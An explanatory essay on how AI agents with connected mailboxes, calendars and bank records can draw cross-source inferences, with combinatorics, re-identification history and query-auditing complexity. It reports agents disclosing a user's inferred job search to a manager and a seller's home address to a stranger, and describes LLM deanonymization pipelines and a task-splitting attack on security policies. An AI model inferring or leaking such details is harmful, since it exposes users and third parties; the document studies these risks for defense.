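# How an AI Agent's Possible Inferences Grow with Its Data Sources, and Whether Review Can Cover Them

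## Connected data sources and the inferences they allow

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. Given a goal, it chooses an action, reads the result, and repeats until it finishes the task. Lahjouji and Colaco (2026) note in *Agents That Know Too Much*, a survey of privacy in these systems, that older chatbots answered a question and stopped. An agent's actions are mostly calls to other software: it searches a mailbox, opens a file, queries a database or sends a message. Many agents also keep notes from one session to the next, and much of the work happens out of the user's sight.

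A source is any body of data that an agent can read, such as a mailbox, a calendar, a file store or a database. A connector is the software that links the agent to a source (companies also market connectors as "apps" or "plugins"). Until late 2024, developers had to build a separate connector for each new source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) then announced a common standard. Under the Model Context Protocol, or MCP, whoever holds a source sets up a program (an MCP server) that exposes the data in a standard form, and any AI application with a matching client can read it. At launch, Anthropic supplied ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and Postgres databases. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, has hosted the protocol since December 2025. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700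 million downloads of the MCP software kits in the 30 days to 23 November 2026, up from a little over 90 million in November 2025. Downloads overstate use, because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but an almost eightfold rise in a year still suggests that developers built many new connectors.

### What assistants can read in late 2026

According to Google's help page *About personalization with Connected Apps*, users can connect its assistant Gemini to Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Chat, their contact list, Search, Maps, Photos, YouTube, and Wallet, which may hold financial account details linked through outside services. Bonk (2026) reported in *Google now lets people connect Gemini to their bank accounts* that in November 2026 Google let people connect their bank accounts too, to analyze spending but not to make purchases. ChatGPT can connect to a similar range of sources.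 OpenAI's *Connect your favorite business tools to ChatGPT* lists Gmail, Google Drive, Outlook, SharePoint, Teams, Slack and GitHub, among others, and in October OpenAI began adding Apple's mail and calendar on every plan, including the free one, according to Mangalam (2026) in *ChatGPT finally gets the iCloud Mail and Calendar plugins*. Two newer products, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots, run on their own cloud computers and can act while the user is doing something else. Grantham-Philips (2026) covered both for the Associated Press in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*.

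Users and administrators authorize these connections source by source. OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the procedure for school IT staff, in which an administrator enables each app for chosen users or roles and the user then signs in to it. Access to the mailbox and access to the calendar are therefore separate decisions, and nobody decides what the agent may infer from the two together. Google warns that connecting an app also gives Gemini access to any data that arrives there later.

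Google says it uses connected data to create "personal insights about you, your relationships, and the people and things" in the user's world. Depending on the settings, this includes matching the user's face in Google Photos with locations and timestamps to infer their interests, relationships and past whereabouts. Google adds that the data may involve subjects the user finds sensitive, such as religion and health.

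### An expense report that mentions a job search

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses an invented case to introduce a privacy benchmark. A user asks a personal assistant to process the week's expenses, and the assistant reads four sources.

| Source | What the agent finds | What that shows by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | A restaurant charge | The user paid for a meal |
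| Calendar | A lunch entry that matches the charge | The user had lunch plans |
| Contacts | A card for Jason M., a recruiter at Competitor Corp. | The user knows a recruiter |
| Search history | A search for "non-compete validity" | The user wondered whether a clause against joining a rival would hold up |

Together, the four suggest that the user is thinking of leaving for the competitor. The agent writes this into the expense report, which goes to the user's manager. The agent did its assigned job of filing expenses, and nobody hacked a tool, planted false data or tampered with its instructions.

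An inference is a conclusion that is drawn from data but not recorded in it. For example, the conclusion that the user is job-hunting is an inference because it is not recorded in any of the four sources, while the user's payment to a restaurant is already in the bank record. The job-hunting conclusion is also a cross-source inference, meaning that at least two sources together support it and no single source does. A supporting set is a set of sources that together support an inference.

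Qiao and colleagues express the idea as three conditions on a conclusion *S*, given the user's instruction *I* and the collection *O* of everything the tools returned. First, *S* must be sensitive. Second, no single return in *O*, read alongside *I*, may be enough to support *S*. Third, some subset *M* of *O* with at least two members must be enough. Evidence supports *S* if a judge applying a fixed rubric to it would hold *S* with high confidence, even if the evidence does not prove *S*.

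A supporting set is minimal if removing any member breaks the support. In the expense case, which sources belong in that set depends heavily on how much evidence one requires. Without the search history, the remaining sources show only a lunch with a recruiter, who could be an old friend. Without the contact card, the lunch could be with anyone. Without the bank charge, nothing confirms that the lunch took place, but many readers would still draw the same conclusion from the calendar, contacts and search history. The minimal set is therefore probably those three sources, with the charge as corroboration, though a stricter judge would require the charge too.

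Inferring something and disclosing it are separate events. The agent could have connected the four facts and still sent the manager a plain list of expenses. An agent can also disclose information it did not have to infer. Grantham-Philips describes the case of Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who let Muse sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. Muse made a deal and gave out Robb's home address, and a stranger showed up outside the house late at night. Muse did not need to infer the address, because Robb had stored it as the pickup address in his Marketplace profile, and he had given Muse an "always allow" permission. A check on disclosure could have caught this, but a check on what the agent's sources imply in combination would have been irrelevant. Inference and disclosure are sometimes harder to separate. Qiao and colleagues note that a sensitive conclusion can appear in the reasoning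 text that some providers display, even when the final answer omits it, and an agent with memory may record a conclusion in one session and mention it in another.

An inference can also be false, even when good evidence supports it. The user in the example might be hiring, with Jason M. supplying candidates, and the non-compete question might be about someone else's contract. The four sources would look the same. The fact that the inference is false may not help the user much, since a manager who reads about a job search can't easily tell whether it is real.

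### Inference, aggregation and the mosaic effect

Database security researchers were working on this problem decades before language models. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues summarized their work in a 1996 *NCSC Technical Report* for the US National Computer Security Center. The work concerned databases with records at several levels of classification, where a user with a low clearance may see only the low-level records. The inference problem is that such a user can deduce high-level facts from low-level data. The aggregation problem is that a collection can deserve a higher classification than any item in it. In both, information gets out without anyone breaking a security mechanism, because the weakness lies in what the data means.

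Two examples of aggregation apply to connected accounts with little change. An employee's name and salary may each be unclassified, while the pairing of the two is sensitive. Each entry in an intelligence agency's telephone book is unclassified, but the whole book is classified. Ashby and colleagues ask what the telephone-book rule is meant to protect, such as the size of the staff or the people with special skills, and hold that this must be decided before the rule is set. For an agent's user, a mailbox, a calendar and a bank record are more sensitive together than any one of them is alone.

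The report also sorts inference channels, the routes from visible data to protected conclusions, by how tight the reasoning is. It takes the scheme from researchers at SRI, and the expense case has room for all of it:

- A deductive channel allows a formal proof from the visible data. If the lunch entry names Jason M. and the contact card gives his employer, it follows that the user planned a lunch with someone from Competitor Corp.
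- An abductive channel allows a proof once someone supplies an assumption. Grant that the restaurant charge paid for that lunch, and it follows that the lunch took place.
- A probabilistic channel exists when the data makes an unauthorized inference likelier than some acceptable limit. The job search belongs here, since no rule of logic leads from a lunch and a web search to a resignation.

A reviewer could in principle use a machine to search for proofs. Reviewing the probabilistic channel, which matters most in a case like this, requires judging both the likelihood and the acceptable limit.

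Intelligence analysts call this difficulty the mosaic effect, in which fragments that reveal little individually can expose a secret when combined. American agencies have since used the idea to justify withholding records that look harmless on their own from freedom-of-information requests, and courts have often deferred to them. Qiao and colleagues describe their expense report as a modern form of the same effect, with an agent instead of a human analyst combining the fragments.

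### What an agent changes

Piecing together information about someone from scattered sources used to take a skilled person a long time, which protected most people. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) measured how much easier this has become. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, removed the directly identifying details, and gave an agent with web search a summary of each person's posts. The agent named 226 of them correctly and 25 wrongly, and abstained on nearly all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, while an investigator might need hours. The hit rate of two in three is probably generous because, as Lermen and colleagues acknowledge, people who advertise their LinkedIn page are easier to find than people in hiding. The price is a more reliable finding,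 and it was just as low for the 25 false inferences as for the correct ones.

Older methods of linking records also needed structured data. ZIP code, birth date and gender together single out 87% of the US population, but using them to link records requires two tables that both contain those columns, which free text doesn't provide. In a second experiment, Lermen and colleagues had a language model extract clues from each person's posts, converted the clues into numerical vectors to search for similar profiles, and had a model reason over the shortlist and state its confidence. At a setting where 99% of the proposed matches were right, this linked 45.1% of the Hacker News accounts to the correct LinkedIn profile, compared with 0.1% for an adaptation of the classical technique. A personal assistant has an easier task because the accounts all belong to one known user, and the agent only has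 to connect a charge to a lunch and the lunch to a contact card.

The classic worry in the 1996 report is an insider, an authorized user who looks for more than the clearance allows. An agent, by contrast, reads sources because its task calls for them, and the task can start automatically. OpenAI lets eligible users set up tasks that start whenever a new Gmail or Slack message arrives. Lahjouji and Colaco observe that more autonomous agents choose which sources to join and retrieve more than they return, with no human inspecting each step, and that agents often hold wider permissions than any single task requires. An agent with access to a credit card takes in the whole transaction history almost at once, the Toronto information scientist Ebrahim Bagheri told Grantham-Philips, and withdrawing the access later does not take back what the agent has seen. A mailbox also contains messages from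 friends and relatives who never agreed to let an agent read them.

An agent's language model also supplies background knowledge. Many database researchers had adopted a "closed-world assumption", which counts only inferences from what the database holds. Ashby and colleagues objected that real adversaries also use common knowledge and common sense. The assumption fails for an agent because it can use the fact that people read up on non-compete clauses before changing jobs, even if no connected source contains that fact. An agent's inference space, the set of all inferences it could draw, therefore depends on both its background knowledge and its connected sources.

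### The dispute over review

Someone who connects a bank account to an agent that already reads their mailbox and calendar approves only the new source, although the agent can now combine it with the other two. People disagree about whether anyone can review everything an agent could infer from its combined sources. One camp holds that nobody can, because the number of combinations roughly doubles with each added source and no list of possible conclusions is complete. Another answers that most combinations are harmless, and that a reviewer who starts from the conclusions worth protecting can check the combinations that matter. A third would control which data the agent may combine and what may leave it, instead of trying to review inferences. This camp can draw on Lahjouji and Colaco's argument for labels that stay with data as an agent combines it.

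## Counting the combinations and the inferences

The claim that combinations roughly double with each added source is correct. A group can include or omit each of *n* sources, so there are 2ⁿ possible groups. One group is empty and *n* groups have a single member, which leaves 2ⁿ − 1 − *n* combinations of two or more. The assistant in the expense case had four sources and therefore 11 combinations: six pairs, four triples and the full set.

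A new source can combine with every non-empty group of the n existing sources, so it adds 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. One approval to connect a twenty-first source therefore adds 1,048,575 combinations, slightly more than the first twenty sources produced altogether.

| Sources | Pairs | Triples | All combinations of two or more | Added by the next source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| 10 | 45 | 120 | 1,013 | 1,023 |
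| 20 | 190 | 1,140 | 1,048,555 | 1,048,575 |

Almost all of the combinations are large groups. With twenty sources, pairs and triples make up about 0.13% of the combinations, while nearly three-quarters have between 8 and 12 members. The total of about a million therefore matters only if an agent can learn things from ten sources at once that it could not learn from two or three.

### Why combinations are not inferences

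Most combinations support no new inference. In the expense case, all four sources together support the job-hunting conclusion only because they include the calendar, the contacts and the search history. The bank record and the contacts together support very little.

One combination of sources can also support many conclusions. A bank record with 1,000 charges and a calendar with 500 entries allow 500,000 comparisons between a charge and an entry. Almost all of these reveal nothing about the user, but the real matches can show where the user eats and which appointments they skipped. The number of comparisons keeps growing as data arrives, even if the user never connects a third source.

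The interaction order of an inference is the number of sources in a minimal supporting set, so the job search inference has order three. An inference can have several minimal sets of different sizes. For example, a location history that placed the user in Competitor Corp.'s lobby might replace both the calendar and the contacts. The location history and the search history would then form a second minimal set, of order two.

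Qiao and colleagues designed their benchmark around nearly the same quantity, which they call "compositional tool depth". They divided its 1,000 test cases equally among depths of two, three, four and five. Each case gives the agent six tools, which allow 57 combinations, and has one designated supporting set. Their measure is slightly narrower than interaction order because the user's task must also require every source in that set.

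### How many minimal sets an inference can have

Suppose that support is monotone, meaning that extra evidence never removes it. Any collection containing a supporting set is then also a supporting set, so a list of the minimal supporting sets describes an inference completely. A combination supports the inference if and only if it contains a set on the list. No set on the list can contain another, because the larger one would not be minimal.

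Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that, for even *n*, such a list has at most C(*n*, *n*/2) members, where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The limit is 6 for four sources, 252 for ten and 184,756 for twenty.

This can be shown by counting the *n*! orders in which the sources could be connected one at a time. A particular set of *k* sources makes up the first *k* connections in *k*!(*n* − *k*)! of those orders, a share of 1/C(*n*, *k*). Because no set on the list contains another, no order can begin with two of them, so their shares add up to at most 1. Sets of *n*/2 sources have the smallest share, 1/C(*n*, *n*/2), so the list can hold at most C(*n*, *n*/2) sets.

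A single conclusion can reach this limit. Suppose each of twenty sources contains one weak sign that the user is ill, and any ten signs, but no fewer, are enough to support that conclusion. There are then 184,756 minimal supporting sets. If support is monotone, one test on all twenty sources together shows whether the agent could reach the conclusion, because if the full collection does not support it, no part of the collection does.

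### When new evidence overturns a conclusion

Support is often not monotone, meaning that adding a source can remove support for an inference. Suppose the user in the expense case also connects a work mailbox, which shows that the user is hiring and that Jason M. supplies candidates. The calendar, contacts and search history suggest a job search on their own, but not when combined with the mailbox. The single test on the full collection now gives false reassurance, because an agent with access to all five sources might read only the original four for the expense report and would then wrongly infer a job search.

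If adding a source can cancel an inference, a list of the minimal sets of sources that support it is no longer a full description, because one also has to know which additions cancel it. For four sources, there are 168 ways to specify which groups support a conclusion if support is monotone, meaning that adding sources never removes it, and 65,536 if support need not be monotone.

Checking sources separately reveals little about what they support together. Dalvi, in *Query Evaluation on a Database Given by a Random Graph*, considered a large random database that an observer sees only through two partial views. As the database grows, the probability of a given fact tends to zero, to one or to something in between. With these three outcomes for each view alone and for both together, there are 27 possible patterns, and Dalvi found examples of all of them. A fact can be almost certainly false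 given either view alone but almost certainly true given both. The reverse can also happen, which Dalvi calls the "non-monotonicity of information disclosure".

Dalvi's example of such a reversal is abstract, but it translates into clinic visits:

- The first view shows that Ana visited clinic B and that some patient of clinic B has diabetes. Matches are rare in this sparse database, so the patient is probably Ana. The view also records that Ana went to clinic E about a broken wrist.
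- The second view supports the diabetes conclusion through clinic E: Ana visited it, and some patient there has diabetes. It also records that Ana went to clinic B about the wrist.

Each view explains away the coincidence in the other, and the diabetes probably belongs to someone else.

Dalvi also proved that knowing the answer for each view separately does not reduce the worst-case difficulty of checking the pair. Real accounts are not random databases, and many pairs are easy to judge. Still, someone who has carefully checked and authorized each source separately may have made no progress on checking the combinations.

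### Redundancy and synergy

*The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition* (Liardi, Down and colleagues, 2026) explains the two basic kinds of interaction with a pair of letters. If both letters contain the same message, they are redundant, and the second adds nothing. If one letter is encrypted and the other explains how to decrypt it, the reader needs both to get the message, which is synergy. A user's accounts contain both kinds. An emailed receipt mostly repeats a charge in the bank record, while a password-protected file and an email containing the password are almost purely synergistic.

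Information theory offers a way to measure this. The mutual information between *X* and *Y* is the average number of bits by which knowing *X* reduces uncertainty about *Y*:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

The mutual information I(X; Y) is zero exactly when *X* and *Y* are independent. Let *X₁* and *X₂* be independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, and let *Y* be their XOR, which is 1 if the flips differ and 0 if they match. Given either flip alone, *Y* is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so I(X₁; Y) = I(X₂; Y) = 0. Together the flips determine *Y*, so I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1 bit.

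Williams and Beer introduced a method in 2010, called partial information decomposition, that splits this joint information into redundancy *R*, the unique contributions *U₁* and *U₂*, and synergy *S*:

- I(X₁; Y) = R + U₁
- I(X₂; Y) = R + U₂
- I(X₁, X₂; Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S

It follows that S − R = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y). This difference is 1 for the XOR and −1 for two copies of the same bit. But three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so measuring synergy alone requires a separate definition of redundancy.

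Researchers have not agreed on a measure of redundancy. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches, and some of the properties that researchers want are incompatible. The choice matters even in very simple cases. Let *Y* be the pair of results from two independent coin flips. The measure that Williams and Beer proposed gives one bit of redundancy, and the equations then give one bit of synergy, although it seems more natural to say that each flip contributes its own bit, with no redundancy or synergy.

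The difficulty grows with the number of sources. According to *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (2025), the number of kinds of joint information among *n* sources is the *n*th Dedekind number minus two, but there are only 2ⁿ − 1 equations to determine them. (Dedekind numbers count the monotone patterns of support, such as the 168 above.) Four sources give 166 unknowns and 15 equations. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) proves that with three or more sources, no decomposition of this type can always recover the total information from its parts, because two systems can have identical parts but different totals.

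These results limit any plan to score a user's connected sources by their synergy. A more basic obstacle is that mutual information is an average over a probability distribution, and nobody has such a distribution for one person's mailbox and calendar. An average can also hide what happens to a particular conclusion. Adding a source never lowers the mutual information, but adding the work mailbox in the expense case removed support for the job-search conclusion. Qiao and colleagues use a judge that needs no distribution, but it outputs only yes or no.

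### Linking keys

A linking key is a value that appears in two sources and shows which of their records belong together. If one table lists patients' names with appointment numbers and another lists appointment numbers with diagnoses, neither table alone reveals who has which illness, but joining them on the appointment number reveals every patient's diagnosis. In Dalvi's model, two record fragments that share such a value almost certainly belong together, while fragments that share nothing may or may not.

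An agent can sometimes link two sources by constructing a key that neither contains. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who posts a screenshot of an acceptance email from a security conference, with the name masked, and says it is for their first paper. Another of their posts mentions good food near campus, and the platform displays the city it came from. That city has only one university, so the agent infers the person's affiliation. It then searches the conference's public list of accepted papers for a first author from that university and finds the person's name. Each step is easy, but the conclusion depends on combining two posts, a fact about the city and a public list.

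### ZIP code, birth date and sex

The best-known real example is a three-way interaction between ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes buying the voter list for Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. The list contained the name, address, ZIP code, birth date and sex of 54,805 voters. Many states were distributing hospital data that omitted names but included the same three fields with each diagnosis. Each field alone reveals little about a person's identity, but the possible values multiply. Two sexes, five ZIP codes and a hundred years of birth dates make 365,000 combinations, far more than the number of voters.

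William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, had records in one such medical data set. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that six people on the voter list had Weld's birth date. Three were men, and Weld was the only one of them in his ZIP code.

The number of facts needed to identify someone varies from person to person, even when the data has the same form for everyone. In *Three Computational Systems for Disclosing Medical Data in the Year 1999*, Sweeney (1998) found that among Cambridge voters, birth date alone was unique for 12%, birth date with sex for 29%, and birth date with five-digit ZIP code for 69%.

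Sweeney estimated that the three fields were likely to single out 87% of the US population, or 216 million of the 248 million people counted in the 1990 census. Golle's *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006) reports much lower figures, 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the gap but suspected that the 1990 census tables were too coarse.

Sweeney's counting rule probably explains much of the difference. The rule divides each ZIP code's residents into age bands and compares the number of people in a band with the number of possible pairs of sex and birth date. For ages 19 to 24, there are 2 × 365 × 6 = 4,380 pairs. If no more than 4,380 people of that age live in the ZIP code, the rule counts all of them as likely to be unique; otherwise, it counts none. But if 4,380 people were assigned these pairs at random, only about 37% would have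 a pair that nobody else had. Golle instead estimated that among *n* people of the same sex and birth year in one ZIP code, about *n* × (364/365)ⁿ⁻¹ have a birthday that none of the others share. Golle's lower estimate therefore looks more reliable.

Golle's figures also depend heavily on how precise the birth date is. The three fields single out 0.2% of the population with only the year of birth, and 4.2% with the month and year.

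A match that looks unique may name the wrong person, because population lists such as the voter list are incomplete and may omit someone else who shares the patient's details. Barth-Jones raised this objection in 2012 under the name "myth of the perfect population register", as *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor* recounts. A statistical model in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* gives Sweeney's match for Weld a 77% chance of being correct. Adding the number of Weld's children would have raised the chance to 99.8%.

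The case also shows that the count depends on whether one counts sources or fields. Linking Weld to a diagnosis takes two sources, the medical data and the voter list, so a reviewer who counts sources would see a single pair, with interaction order two. The three-way interaction is between fields, and there are many more fields than sources. Sweeney lists 50 fields in a set of hospital records from Illinois, which allow about 1.1 quadrillion combinations of two or more.

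Checking only small combinations of fields can also fail. Sweeney examined an early version of μ-Argus, a European program for anonymizing data, which tested combinations of at most three fields. In a sample the program had treated, a white man with birth year 1964 and ZIP code 02138 was still unique. The program missed him because it took all four fields to single him out.

### What grows, and how fast

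People use "combinatorial explosion" loosely for three different quantities: the number of combinations of sources available to an agent, the number of conclusions those sources could support, and the number of conclusions the agent actually draws. Only the number of combinations is certain to grow exponentially with the number of sources.

The number of supportable conclusions grows exponentially if combinations of every size keep supporting conclusions that no smaller combination supports. To extend the XOR example, suppose each of twenty sources contains one independent random bit, and the question for each combination is whether its bits add up to an odd number. If even one bit is missing, the two answers are equally likely. Each of the 1,048,555 combinations of two or more sources therefore supports a different conclusion. But these conclusions all follow from the same twenty bits, and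 hardly anyone would care about most of them. Encryption schemes can deliberately split a secret so that every piece is needed to recover it. Mailboxes and calendars do not normally have that structure, so exponential growth in conclusions that matter to anyone seems unlikely, though no theorem rules it out.

If the interaction order has a ceiling, the number of possible inferences grows polynomially with the number of sources, provided that each minimal set supports only a limited number of conclusions. With a ceiling of three, cross-source inferences have at most 1,330 possible minimal sets for twenty sources and 10,660 for forty. Doubling the sources therefore multiplies the possible sets by about eight, while the number of all combinations rises from about a million to about a trillion. Raising the ceiling to five increases the maximum for twenty sources to 21,679 sets. Whether real accounts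 have a ceiling, and where it lies, is an empirical question that the benchmark from Qiao and colleagues cannot answer, because it stopped at five by design. Limiting each reasoning step to two facts does not impose a ceiling, because a chain of small steps can produce a conclusion that depends on all of the evidence, as in the example from Chen and colleagues.

The number of supportable conclusions levels off when new sources mostly repeat old ones, or when only a fixed set of conclusions is being considered, as in tests that start from a list. For example, *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* estimates that ZIP code, sex and birth date carry about 29.7 bits, and picking one person out of the US population takes between 28 and 29. The estimate assumes that the fields are independent and evenly distributed, but they aren't, so the three fields don't single out everyone. Once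 an agent has identified someone, though, further identifying facts add nothing to that conclusion. The number of supportable conclusions can even fall, as when emails in a work mailbox show that a suspected job search was something else.

The number of conclusions an agent draws depends mainly on how people use it. An agent that reads five sources for a task processes all the text together and draws whatever conclusions the model happens to generate, rather than checking each of the 26 combinations. Ten tasks a day with twenty conclusions each would come to 73,000 a year, whether the user had connected ten sources or twenty. More sources can still change which conclusions the agent draws, and it may draw more if it gathers more data per task. An agent can also draw conclusions that its sources do not support, which any count of supporting sets leaves out.

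## The case that review cannot cover the space

Eran Kahana, an attorney at Maslon LLP and a fellow at Stanford Law School, makes this case for companies in the February 2026 essay *Context Stewardship*. Companies already review each source before they let an AI system read it. Kahana argues that these reviews cover only access, so nobody decides what the system may conclude from several approved sources together. The system can then draw an inference that was "never permitted" because it was "simply never prevented".

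In one of Kahana's examples, an assistant combines a medical appointment in a calendar, test results in an email thread and an insurance tier in a customer database to infer a health condition. A source-by-source review might catch this, because an email with test results is sensitive by itself and may even name the condition. The inference in another example is harder to catch. A senior engineer commits code less often, has midday calendar blocks marked "personal", and has visited the company wiki's pages on equity vesting and non-compete clauses. An assistant that reads all three records could infer that the engineer may leave, although nobody would think to restrict any of them.

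Even a complete list of possible inferences would leave a reviewer with difficult decisions. Kahana describes an assistant that a company has authorized to read email, meeting transcripts, project records and peer reviews to help manage workloads. Comparing finished tasks with time spent in meetings could help a manager share out work more fairly. The assistant could also use the same data to compare the tone of someone's emails with their peer reviews and predict their performance rating, which Kahana finds invasive.

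Kahana writes that three sources allow a manageable set of inferences, but that with fifteen the set has grown far faster than the number of sources: "No individual review of each source can meaningfully cover that space." This claim is about reviewing each source separately, and Kahana proposes a review of combinations, called Inference Boundary Mapping. Before deployment, technical staff identify what the system could infer from each combination, and legal staff decide which inferences fit the purpose of the access. They record the result for each use of the system and revisit it periodically.

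Kahana concedes that many combinations are harmless or useful, that some companies already attempt risk analysis across systems, and that existing regulation could often accommodate the problem. The most important concession here is that a system with fifteen sources can "draw inferences that no pre-deployment review will fully anticipate". That comes close to saying that nobody can review everything, although Kahana still thinks an incomplete review is better than none. The essay names no company that has tried the mapping. An August update, Stanford Law School's *From List to Restatement-Like Framework* (2026), describes the wider framework as ongoing research and does not mention context stewardship.

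### Tallam's definition of aggregation inference

A more formal version comes from Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*. Suppose that agents have authorized access to resources *d₁* to *dⱼ*, and that a function *f* combines these into a result *r*:

f(d₁, d₂, …, dⱼ) → r

Aggregation inference, in Tallam's sense, is the problem of deciding whether the person who made the request may see *r*. The answer depends on that person as well as the data. In the expense case, the user is allowed to know about their own job search, but the manager may not be. Even a reviewer who found every possible inference would have to decide who may see each one.

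Tallam calls the problem "genuinely unsolved in the general case" and explains why it is harder for agents than for databases. The function *f* is now a neural network, whose behavior nobody has formally specified. An agent may also discover and open new resources during a task, so nobody can list *d₁* to *dⱼ* in advance. The person who receives *r* may not know which resources contributed to it. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026), a paper on a personal agent, also lists detecting cross-source inference as a challenge for future research.

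"Unsolved" describes the state of research, and Tallam does not prove that a solution is impossible. Tallam cites an attack as evidence that the problem occurs in practice. The attack splits a request into harmless-looking subtasks that together violate a security policy, and it had a 71% success rate across 14 business scenarios, presumably 10 of the 14. But combining identifying details was only one of the attack's four mechanisms, so the figure does not show how often aggregation alone succeeds.

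### How long a full review would take

Suppose a reviewer works 2,080 hours a year and needs ten minutes to decide what a combination of sources could reveal and whether that is acceptable. Ten minutes is probably too short for a combination of ten sources.

| Sources | All pairs | All triples | All combinations of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 15 | 17.5 hours | 76 hours | 2.6 working years |
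| 20 | 32 hours | 190 hours | 84 working years |
| 21 | 35 hours | 222 hours | 168 working years |

Each new source slightly more than doubles the number of combinations, so someone with twenty sources who approves one more adds another 84 years of review. Stanford Law School's essay also proposes a separate boundary for each use of a system, so reviewing an assistant with fifteen sources and five uses would take 13 years instead of 2.6.

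Faster review only postpones the problem. Software that judged one combination per second would take 12 days to review every combination of twenty sources, 34 years for thirty, and about 35,000 years for forty. A thousand copies running in parallel could review the combinations of thirty sources in 12 days, but forty sources would still take them about 35 years.

The budget assumes that someone must examine every combination separately. Testing all the sources together takes one check, but it can give false reassurance, as the work mailbox did in the expense case. A reviewer who stops at pairs and triples of twenty sources needs 222 hours, or less than six weeks, while ruling out inferences of every order by hand takes the full 84 years.

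### When one check is hard

The time budget treats every check as equally easy. Database researchers have studied how hard a single check can be, in a problem called query auditing. Someone who holds private values answers questions about groups of them, and an auditor checks whether the answers so far determine a value that should stay secret.

For example, let *a*, *b* and *c* be three salaries in thousands of dollars, and suppose the database has released three sums:

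- a + b = 110
- b + c = 130
- a + c = 120

No salary can be worked out from any two of these sums. For example, the first two are consistent with salaries of 50, 60 and 70, but also with 70, 40 and 90. With all three, adding the first and last sums and subtracting the middle one gives 2*a* = 100, so *a* is 50, *b* is 60 and *c* is 70. An auditor who examined the answers only in pairs would approve every pair and miss the disclosure.

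In *Secure Databases* (1979), Dobkin, Jones and Lipton worked through a larger example with nine political donors. The database gives only twelve totals, each for three donors who share an attribute, such as an industry or a region. Together, the totals determine all nine donations, including the first donor's $60,000. Dobkin and colleagues noted that ordinary access controls do not solve this problem because they judge each access separately, while the danger of a query depends on what the database has already answered. Forty-seven years later, Kahana made much the same complaint about source-by-source authorization.

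If the values can be any real numbers, an auditor can use linear algebra to check whether the sums reveal any of them. The auditor writes each sum as a row of ones and zeros that mark which values it includes. The answers determine a value if and only if some weighted combination of the rows has a 1 in that value's column and 0 everywhere else. Gaussian elimination checks for such a combination in time that grows roughly with the cube of the table's size. Three hundred sums have about 2³⁰⁰ subsets, but the auditor doesn't have to go through them, so a huge number of combinations does not by itself make review impossible.

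With yes/no values, the same method can miss a disclosure. Shmatikov, in *Query Auditing*, gives three sums over four values:

- x + y + w = 1
- y + z = 1
- x + z = 1

If the values can be any real numbers, these equations have many solutions, and none of the four values can be determined. But suppose each value is 0 or 1, recording whether someone has a disease. The last two sums make *x* and *y* equal, so *x* + *y* is either 0 or 2, and the first sum rules out 2. So *x* and *y* are 0, while *w* and *z* are 1.

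Kleinberg, Papadimitriou and Raghavan (2000) proved that checking whether a set of answers exposes a yes/no value is coNP-complete. An auditor can show that a value is safe by producing two databases that fit all the answers but differ in that value. To show that a value is exposed, the auditor must show that it is the same in every database that fits, and all known methods for this take exponential time in the worst case. A method that always finished in polynomial time would prove that P = NP, which few researchers expect.

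Kleinberg and colleagues also found an efficient algorithm for records that have a single order, such as age, when each sum covers an unbroken range, such as everyone from 30 to 40. The problem is hard again when the ranges are in two dimensions. They also proposed an approximate auditor that never allows a disclosure but refuses some harmless queries. It relies on everyone in the database having a counterpart with the opposite value who appears in exactly the same sums. Swapping the two would change no answer, so the answers cannot reveal which of them has the disease.

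### Which kinds of answers are easy to audit

*Computational Complexity of Auditing Finite Attributes in Statistical Databases* (Jonsson and Krokhin, 2008) classifies cases of the auditing problem as easy or hard when values come from a finite set. In the table, "easy" means a polynomial-time method exists, and "hard" means the problem is coNP-complete.

| Answers released | Possible values | Auditing |
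|---|---|---|
| Maximums only, or minimums only | Any finite set of numbers | Easy |
| Sums modulo the number of possible values | 0 up to any fixed limit | Easy |
| Sums, arithmetic means or medians | 0 or 1 | Hard |
| Maximums and minimums together | 0 or 1 | Hard |
| Geometric means | 0 or 1 | Easy |
| Geometric means | 1 or 2 | Hard |

Working out what a set of maximums reveals is easy because each one limits every value in its group. If the larger of the first and second values is 9, and the larger of the first and third is 4, then the first is at most 4 and the second must be 9. Minimums work the same way in reverse. Working out what a mix of maximums and minimums reveals is much harder. If every value is 0 or 1, a maximum of 1 means that at least one value in the group is 1, and a minimum of 0 means that at least one is 0. A long list of these conditions can encode a satisfiability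 problem, the standard example of a problem with no known efficient method.

An auditor may also care about secrets that the answers narrow down without fully revealing them. Jonsson and Krokhin proved that checking for this can be harder. With four possible values, for instance, there are some kinds of queries for which an auditor can quickly tell whether the answers leave only one possibility, but telling whether they leave at most two is coNP-complete.

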